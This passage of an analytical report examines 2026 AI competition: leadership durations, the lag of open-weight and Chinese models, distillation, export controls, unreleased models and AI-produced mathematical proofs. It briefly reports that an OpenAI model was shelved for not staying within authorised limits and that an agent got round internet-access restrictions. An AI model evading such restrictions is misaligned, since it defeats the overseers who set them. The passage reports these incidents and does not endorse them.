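| o3-pro | OpenAI | June 2025 | 58 | OpenAI |

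A company can stay in first place much longer than any of its models. In three of these six cases OpenAI replaced its own model, and o1-mini and o1 together kept it in first place for 194 days. A company that released a slightly better model every month could lead for years, with each model leading for only a month.

Some changes in the lead are also too small to mean much. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.6 and 155.9, but each score's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a new leader, and estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several leads.

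The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two readings of the record. One is that GPT-4's lead lasted so long partly because it started so far ahead. The other is that competition has since become much fiercer, with smaller steps between one leader and the next.

At the end of 2026, users disagreed about which model was best. In early December Zvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but he was mostly using Claude Opus 5.5 because he found Astra less useful in many ways. A week earlier he had quoted a user who said Google's Gemini Neon had solved problems that no other model, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2, could solve. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were close enough that the best model depended on the task.

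All the leaders have been American. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### Measuring how far behind the open models are

Most of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months. It put the lag at four months for the first five months of 2026.

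Epoch calculates the lag by taking the best open-weight model on a given day and finding the last date on which the world's best model was no better. On 1 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 151.4. The world's best score was 150.5 until 18 November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.4. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five and a half months behind.

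The published figure of four months comes from a more generous rule. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, as in the example, the average lag is six months.

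*How far behind are open models* measures, for each of 17 tests, the time between the first closed model to pass a certain score and the first open model to do so. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers may be training their models on the public questions, or on very similar ones.

The private tests could also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where the models sometimes run badly. OpenAI has also had access to one of the supposedly private tests, FrontierMath, which may have raised its scores. The analysis still suggests that the gap is even larger in real work, because big American companies have more business customers and learn from what goes wrong, but presents this as speculation.

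Both methods show how old the abilities of today's open models are, but not how long rivals will need to match today's best closed model. If a company made a breakthrough tomorrow that nobody could copy for three years, the second method would not record that gap until somebody closed it.

### The gap in cyberattack skills

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared how well recent open-weight models and older closed ones can break into computer systems. It tested them on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longest simulation, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far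 as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI warned that this says little about how soon open models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps in its records. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, and AISI tested it together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results:

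| Test | Leading American models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the table shows what the models can do for their developers. Ordinary customers get much less. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The tests differ, so this doesn't show that the gap has grown since June, but there is no sign that it has closed.

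A lag of several months matters less to someone who doesn't need the best model. In *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (Axios, 2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer compared using the best models for everyday work to driving a Ferrari to the supermarket. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Open models are also cheap. A full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get nearly as far.

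### How DeepSeek caught up

DeepSeek's R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on some tests. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that training R1 took about a tenth of the computation used for o1, though the figure for o1 is a speculative guess. The essay considers how a company with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up with them. It judges each method by whether it helps the follower more than the leader, since a saving that both can use leaves a tenfold gap unchanged.

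DeepSeek developed some of its methods itself, including a way for a model to use less memory while it writes and a way to train a model with less computation by comparing several of its attempts at the same problem. Larger companies can use these methods too, because DeepSeek published them. These companies also run more experiments, and most of the field's biggest recent advances came from OpenAI and Google.

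It also benefited from knowing that reasoning models worked. After OpenAI showed one, several laboratories followed within months, some using several times less computation. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first did. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits DeepSeek with changing direction faster than many American companies.

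Researchers who change jobs carry ideas with them, but they move both to and from the leading companies, and the leaders pay more. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Job changes therefore spread methods quickly among the leading American companies but probably help DeepSeek less.

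Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, favours followers more clearly, because the leader has no better model to copy. In the best-documented example, DeepSeek used answers from its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba. On difficult competition mathematics problems, R1 scored 79.8 percent, while the largest of these models scored 72.6 percent and the smallest 28.9 percent. Much of R1's ability carried over, but only to a model of reasonable size.

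Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying in this way by training models on Claude's answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, when about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. That could have improved MiniMax's models considerably. But the accusation concerns Claude, and it doesn't explain how DeepSeek matched a model from OpenAI.

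Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar charge about Kimi K3, which he said Moonshot had trained on answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that the cyber results support him. Anthropic blocks requests for help with advanced attacks, so a model trained on Fable's answers would learn little about them, and Kimi K3 is much weaker at attacks than at general work. But Kimi K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had simply put less effort into cyberattacks. Interconnects argues that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3. The timing gives this view some support, because Kimi K3 came out less than six weeks after Fable 5, and Fable's answers could probably have influenced only the last stage of its training.

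Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for part of a tenfold shortage of computing power, but probably not all. Falling costs also help latecomers. Epoch AI reports that within a year or less, a model that fits on a consumer graphics card can match what only the best models could do before. The leaders benefit from the same savings, which they can spend on a larger model.

None of these accusations involves theft of a model itself. A follower that stole a model would not have to train it, but would still lack the version the leader was building next.

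### What keeps the followers behind

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. OpenAI spent even more. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on the final training of their models, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. Copying also takes time. A company that understood a new model perfectly on the day of its release might still need three months to train its own.

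However, computing power doesn't guarantee a lead. Epoch AI lists speculative estimates that Elon Musk's xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4 scored about three points lower. Meta, one of the world's richest companies, was about four months behind OpenAI. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored slightly lower than OpenAI's best model from December 2025.

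American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers can't yet make equally good ones in large numbers. Chinese companies can get round the controls by smuggling chips or renting them through cloud services, and Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had access to some of Nvidia's restricted chips. Epoch guesses that the difference in computing power has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the lag in ability has too. In April 2026 it thought the difference was unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because of the export controls and because Chinese chip production is hard to expand quickly. The difference could grow as American companies build data centres with millions of chips. Tang Jie, who runs Zhipu, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

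Export controls hold back China without giving any one American company an advantage over the others. They can help keep the number of leaders small, but they can't reduce it to one.

Outsiders' access to strong models also depends on a few companies' decisions. Meta argued for open models in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has also kept some of its best recent models closed. Baidu moved from closed to open models after the success of R1. If Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek all stopped releasing their parameters, the open-weight lag could double within months even if nobody's research slowed down.

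### The models that outsiders can't test

Developers can also hold back their models' strongest abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the cyber risk level it calls critical. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The restriction is meant for safety, but it also protects OpenAI's lead by keeping rivals from getting answers they could distil into their own models.

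Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by 26 November, according to Zvi. For about two months, then, anyone who measured OpenAI's lead by its public models was measuring an older model than its best.

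This wasn't unusual. METR found three unreleased models at Anthropic in the autumn, and OpenAI had another that it used for mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of the lag for open models is probably too short for this reason. If a company keeps each model to itself for three months before releasing it, and open-weight developers match it four months after release, they are seven months behind.

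The calculation changes if rivals also have unreleased models. If two companies each wait three months to release a model, the private gap between them is the same as the public one. Counting unreleased models therefore changes the estimated gap between the leading companies and everyone else more than the gap among the leaders. One leader could still have something the others lack, and public scores would not show it.

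A developer also gains little from a model it isn't using. OpenAI announced in September that it would pause training and much of its other work with its most capable models, after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra may have done little to speed up OpenAI's research during the weeks of the pause, while Anthropic's staff were using their best internal model every day.

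### A few leaders, closely followed

The evidence suggests a small group of leading companies rather than a single dominant project or a world of many equals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have traded first place and are usually weeks apart. Perhaps half a dozen other companies follow, most of them four to ten months behind. Everyone else uses what these companies sell or give away.

Open-weight models that trail the leaders matter more to scientists outside the leading companies than their rank suggests. A university that downloads GLM-5.3 can keep using it whatever Z.ai or the leading American companies decide later. The university still needs the hardware to run the model, but the model is roughly as capable as those the leaders' customers were using in the spring.

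This arrangement may not last. In *Publication decisions for large language models* (2022), Cottier expected some developers to keep answering closed models with open ones until at least 2027. After that, he thought it more likely than not that this source of open models would shrink substantially, perhaps because the leaders were too far ahead to copy or because the followers judged their own models too dangerous to release.

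The leaders can also use more copies of better models for their own research than anyone else can, and Epoch AI expects this advantage to matter much more in the next few years. If METR is right that Anthropic is progressing at twice its former pace, a rival six months behind it now trails by about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year. Epoch and AISI report the lag in calendar time, so their figure would still be six months.

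## Mathematics in the autumn of 2026, when several laboratories reached the same results

Unlike public test scores, a published proof can show what a company's unreleased models can do. Between May and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced solutions to problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades, and many of the solutions came from models that nobody outside the company could use. A capable enough system could do this work without waiting for laboratory instruments or suppliers, so if one AI system were going to take over a whole science, it would probably start with mathematics.

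Most of these proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean lets people trust a proof that nobody has read, within limits. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Lean confirms that an argument establishes the claim at the top of the file, but people still have to check that this claim matches the famous problem and that the proof adds no assumptions. Someone could cheat by redefining a symbol so that the claim becomes trivially true, or by exploiting a bug in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation*, the usual precautions are to run the proof on separately written versions of Lean and to use a program called a comparator to look for altered definitions.

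### The first results, from May to August

In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that AI could solve problems at about contest level, according to Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. That was out of date by May, when an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specially for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

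Google's results that month were smaller but cheaper. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that Google's system solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, and 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of number sequences, for a few hundred dollars per problem. A language model wrote each proof in Lean, and when Lean found an error, the model used the error message to try again. The simplest version of the system could also prove all nine Erdős results, though it cost more than the elaborate versions on the hardest. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google's customers could also use, so an outside group with some money could have built something similar.

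In August an internal version of OpenAI's next model, Astra, produced ten results in fields from geometry to quantum computing. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding them at roughly $2,000, based on the public price of the company's existing model, Sol. The same month, Anthropic said that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics.

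### Navier–Stokes and a mistaken rumour

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but nobody knew whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize problems, will accept a proof of any one of four statements about Navier–Stokes. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always stays smooth, either in endless space or in a space that repeats itself. In statements C and D, a fluid in those spaces can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on it.

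Just before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge had found blowups under a smooth force in three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe a frictionless fluid. Alpöge works for Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. They used several models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a Lean-checked proof for the Euler equations by 22 August. According to The Next Web, they published Lean files that anyone can check.

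OpenAI announced twelve hours later that it had proved statements C and D. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how. The company started training a new model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, so they set the model to work on all the open ones and some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents running the model worked together for about 50 hours and found that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up even without an outside force. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler proof and passed the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents had the answer on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

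The proof doesn't show whether a fluid can blow up with no force acting on it, so statements A and B could still be true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also notes that the result has no immediate practical use, because real fluids are made of molecules. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

Few universities could have paid for such an effort, even if OpenAI had sold access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion they wrote on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

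The rumour that started this was wrong. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a related problem, though they believed they also had a proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI's researchers now had reason to think AI could solve a Millennium problem, and they had a strong new model to try.

### Who deserves the credit for Navier–Stokes

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted the same method to solve the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied this. "We did not use their prompt or models or proof," he said, according to Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

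OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw Buckmaster and Alpöge's work before publication, and that nobody looked up their user data. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. It acknowledges that the pair were the first to show a blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force.

The proofs don't settle the dispute. Bubeck said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, and the result was different too, since it involved no outside force. On Navier–Stokes, however, OpenAI's method resembles the pair's. The resemblance is less suspicious because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already spent years publishing work on that method. They built a blowup from an infinite series of layers, each with a smooth force acting on it. The combined force was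 not smooth, so the result fell short of what the Clay Institute required. Both groups using AI found ways to keep it smooth. OpenAI also says it gave all four Clay statements to different groups of agents. If so, some would have tried the version with a force regardless of what the company had heard.

The dispute affects people who have never worked on fluids. As Axios observes, researchers now have to ask whether they can safely use an AI company's tools for unpublished work. Mathematicians who decide it isn't safe could run an open-weight model on their own computers, but that model would be weaker.

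### Unique Games and the 722 manuscripts

Three days later, on 11 September, another rumour had the opposite effect. Dor Minzer, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), received messages saying that OpenAI had proved the unique games conjecture and might publish at any moment. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how he and two colleagues rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

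The conjecture concerns puzzles such as colouring a map where each pair of neighbouring countries has a rule under which the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. It says that even if some colouring obeys 99 percent of the rules, it can be extremely hard to find one that obeys even 1 percent. By 7 October the people in this race had published work, but Quanta Magazine was still calling the AI proof a rumour.

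On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, drawn from about 4,000 problems, by the model that had solved Navier–Stokes. Outsiders still could not use the model. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). A mathematician who needed a week to understand each one would take about 14 years to read them all.

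### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website on 20 November. He believed that he and Claude had proved both the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, and a broader version called the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, which differs from the actual count by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error for the numbers up to *x* is always less than √*x* · ln(*x*) / 8π once *x* is above a few thousand. That would keep the error for a trillion below about 1.1 million, and the limit would also hold for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

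Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. The method depends on counting how many times over a function equals zero at a point. Mathematicians normally do this by differentiating, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude replaced this step with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. Alpöge says that he chose the setting and that Claude worked out how long the chain should be. A sum over the first *X* numbers needs about √*X* links, so a sum over the first trillion needs about a million.

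He published only the Lean code, about 17 million lines, because his attempts to get a readable version had run to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Sutherland at MIT had compiled it by around noon that day, and Simon DeDeo at Carnegie Mellon University followed a few hours later. The next day two independent groups announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines.

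Alpöge did not say which version of Claude he used, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out, so we can't tell whether a paying customer could have done the same.

Alpöge may have owed something important to OpenAI. The timeline in his note begins on 6 October with "Stepanov determinant" and ends on 16 November with the generalized Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) identifies the first entry as an OpenAI announcement. The date fits, since OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts that day, and they included a result about the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also wrote that he had combined two ideas from a simple setting, one of which was "already new and shocking".

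So the proof very probably built on work that OpenAI had published about six weeks earlier. It is harder to judge how much time this saved, because Stepanov's original method had been public for 57 years and Anthropic had already been working on the problem in August. But OpenAI had the new idea first, and it also had a model that had just solved a Millennium problem. It published the idea, and an employee of its closest rival used it to prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. In the two-firm calculation for AI research, this counts as a very large spillover.

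Someone working without AI may also have been close. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, hurriedly posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician, had been examining it for months. The manuscript still has substantial gaps, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and an earlier attempt by Masullo did not hold up.

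### Two proofs in one day

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, about six hours apart. The conjecture dates from 1979 and concerns formulas that are easy to write down but may be impossible to calculate efficiently.

The determinant and the permanent are two formulas that show the difference. Both take a square grid of numbers, multiply entries together in every permitted combination and add up the products, but the determinant also gives half of the products a minus sign. A grid with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and if VP ≠ VNP, none exists.

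An internal research version of Claude wrote Anthropic's proof, the accompanying paper and the Lean code, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. OpenAI's proof also came with Lean code and took a partly different approach. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic's proof has passed three separately written checking programs. When the proof came out, Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had checked it.

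The next day OpenAI published nine more papers. In one, OpenAI claims to settle how fast two large grids of numbers can be multiplied, a question open since 1969. With the method taught in school, doubling the length of each side multiplies the work by 8. According to the paper, the best possible method multiplies it by only about 4.8 (2^2.25). Training an AI model consists largely of such multiplications, so the result might eventually make AI cheaper, and OpenAI made it available to its competitors by publishing it. However, a method that is faster on enormous grids can be slower on the sizes people use.

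Google followed in December with a claimed proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often certain structures appear in number theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) says the proof came from Gemini 4 working inside Cogentic, a system of many agents. Google had announced Gemini 4 in September with restricted access. It did not release the Lean code when it announced the proof, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

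| Result | Announced | Model | Who could use the model | How far checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | May | Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI | Outside mathematicians |
| Nine other Erdős problems | May | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google's customers | Lean, then people |
| Euler equations blow up under a smooth force | 7 September | Several from Anthropic and OpenAI | Customers, at least for OpenAI's | Lean, with public files |
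| Navier–Stokes equations blow up under a smooth force | 8 September | Unreleased OpenAI model | OpenAI | Lean |
| 722 manuscripts | 6 October | The same OpenAI model | OpenAI | Lean for many of them |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Claude, version unknown | Unknown | Lean, by several independent groups |
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's proof | 23 November | Internal version of Claude | Anthropic | Lean, with three separate checkers |
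| A case of Cohen–Lenstra | December | Gemini 4 | Restricted at launch | Google's own Lean check |

### Whether these were multiple discoveries

Scientists have often made the same discovery at about the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a society has the necessary earlier ideas, somebody is almost bound to combine them.

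Robert Merton, another sociologist, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). (His "singleton" is a discovery that only one person makes, not a singleton in Bostrom's sense.) Merton thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because others gave up when they read that someone had beaten them to it. He pointed out that scientists hurry into print for fear of being second, as Minzer and his colleagues did in September. Scientists would have little reason to hurry if they thought nobody else could do the work.

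Merton's theory also allows for genius. He noted that Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist, made at least 32 discoveries that other people also made. On this view, a great scientist does alone what many lesser ones would have done between them. An AI system could likewise produce a large share of the world's mathematics, even though most of it would have appeared without that system.

Lists of multiple discoveries can mislead, however, because the discoveries are sometimes less alike than they seem. The historian Thomas Kuhn (1959) made this objection in *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery*, which looks at twelve scientists who supposedly all found the same law. The objection applies to September's results, because Buckmaster and Alpöge did not prove what OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes, and even the two Euler results were different theorems.

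VP ≠ VNP is the clearest case of two companies proving the same result. OpenAI is very unlikely to have started work after seeing Anthropic's proof, because it had only six hours and its Navier–Stokes agents had needed 88 hours. It may have finished days earlier and hurried to publish when Anthropic did. It could also have heard a rumour beforehand, as it had in September. The two companies' models also learned from much of the same published mathematics, so they had more in common than Newton and Leibniz did.

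There is only one Riemann proof so far. The result will count as a multiple discovery only if Masullo, or someone else who can show that they worked independently, completes another.

Rumours weaken the case for independent discovery, but they do little to support the idea of a single dominant system. A company that learns from a rumour which problem to try still needs a model that can solve it. OpenAI went from a mistaken rumour to a Lean-checked proof in less than a week, so it already had nearly everything it needed. If it had also seen the pair's method, as Buckmaster suspected, its model would deserve less credit for originality. Even then, two groups would have had AI good enough to complete a programme that its human inventors had not completed.

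### Who had the models and who got the proofs

At least two developers could do this kind of mathematics by the autumn of 2026. OpenAI is publicly known to have solved more problems, and Anthropic had a part in solving the most famous one. Google's position is less clear, because its May results were easier and its December claim still needs an outside check. We can compare OpenAI and Anthropic directly on VP ≠ VNP, where they published six hours apart, though the gap between when they finished may have been different.

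Far fewer people could use the best models than could read what the models produced. Only OpenAI's staff could decide what the Navier–Stokes model worked on, and they chose the Millennium problems. By contrast, biologists using AlphaFold's free database had chosen their own questions.

Buckmaster and Alpöge showed how much outsiders could do with commercially available models. They had a checked proof for the Euler equations six days before OpenAI started training its Navier–Stokes model. But Buckmaster is an expert on fluid equations, and the pair had worked on the problem for most of a year, while OpenAI's agents needed about two days for their own Euler result. Alpöge also wasn't entirely an outsider, and may have had better access to Claude than most people.

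Everyone got the proofs at the same time. A mathematician in Chile could download the VP ≠ VNP proofs as soon as a competitor in California could. Companies may have published their proofs partly because a proof is usually worth more to them as publicity than as a secret. The blog post *End of Civilization News* attributes the companies' sudden interest in Erdős's problems to the trillion-dollar stock market flotations that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. He called the timing "horrible" and said the cynical explanation was false. Whatever the motive in his case, companies that compete for investors have more reason to publish impressive mathematics than a company with no rivals would.

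### What mathematicians objected to

Many mathematicians complained that Alpöge had announced a proof he did not yet understand. He admitted that his summary of some parts "might make zero sense". Conrad called releasing the proof in that state "frankly completely outrageous", and Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called the release "garbled", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that 17 million lines of code do not explain why something is true, as mathematics is supposed to do.

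In June, the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Peter Scholze endorsed the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians about the threats that AI poses to their field. He wrote that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics". If he is right, a machine that proves every theorem hasn't done the world's mathematics until people understand the proofs, which could take a very long time.

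The objection was strongest on the day of the announcement. Since then Claude has cut the length of the code by more than 99 percent, and Fields medallists are beginning to understand the argument, according to Defector. James Maynard, one of the medallists, thought it could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it. AI may therefore help explain results as well as prove them. But a short proof can still be hard to follow, and mathematicians have had far less time for the hundreds of less famous results.

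Defector raises a different worry, that mathematics could run out of good questions. Mathematicians usually come up with new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and they won't have that struggle if AI settles the old ones in a weekend. This worry may be wrong, since new methods also suggest new questions. After November's results, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, said he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP, a more famous relative of VP ≠ VNP, might not be far away.

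Nobody has worked out how to share the credit. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal for the ideas behind the blowup proofs, although an AI company finished the most famous one. Before the Clay Institute considers a prize, a solution must appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and then at least two years must pass. The institute hasn't decided who would get the $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules predate AI.

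### Findings the companies kept back

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that leading AI companies had told it about "recent discoveries" affecting the security of some current encryption systems. It urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch to newer kinds of encryption faster. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that the agency did not say what the discoveries were or which systems they affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on "something" that was a big deal but could not yet give all the details, according to La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*.

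Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical finding about the mathematics behind some newer encryption methods. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that Anthropic said the finding had no practical consequences for today's security systems. The NSA and two other government bodies likewise said that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, still considered the situation unclear the day after the warning.

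These discoveries are the main exception to the open publication of the autumn's results, but no single company kept them entirely to itself. The government learned of them, and eight companies, including Apple, Oracle and several competing AI developers, signed a statement supporting its advice, though they may not all know the details. Those who know the details have a good reason to withhold them, because people need time to replace vulnerable systems before criminals or hostile states learn how to attack them. In the meantime, the details could be stolen. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* notes that AI companies have themselves proved vulnerable to hackers.

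Secrecy also hides multiple discoveries. In the early 1970s, mathematicians working for British intelligence invented public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic. American academics invented it again within a few years and published it, and the British government admitted only in 1997 that its mathematicians had invented it first. If two AI companies have now found the same weakness in an encryption system, the public has no way of knowing.

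The companies also cannot be sure that the secret will last. Anyone with a comparable model could look for the same weakness, and they know from the NSA's warning that there is something to find. In September, a mistaken rumour was enough to prompt OpenAI to start a search.

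## Biology and medicine, where experiments set the pace

A new drug takes years to test because researchers have to give it to patients and wait, whereas mathematicians used computers to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company listed in Hong Kong, used AI to choose a target for a fatal lung disease and design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on it. This took about 18 months, but the drug's final trial began in September 2026 and should run until the end of 2029. An AI system that did the world's medical research alone would have to avoid such waits or control the laboratories and hospitals that test drugs.

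### From target to approval

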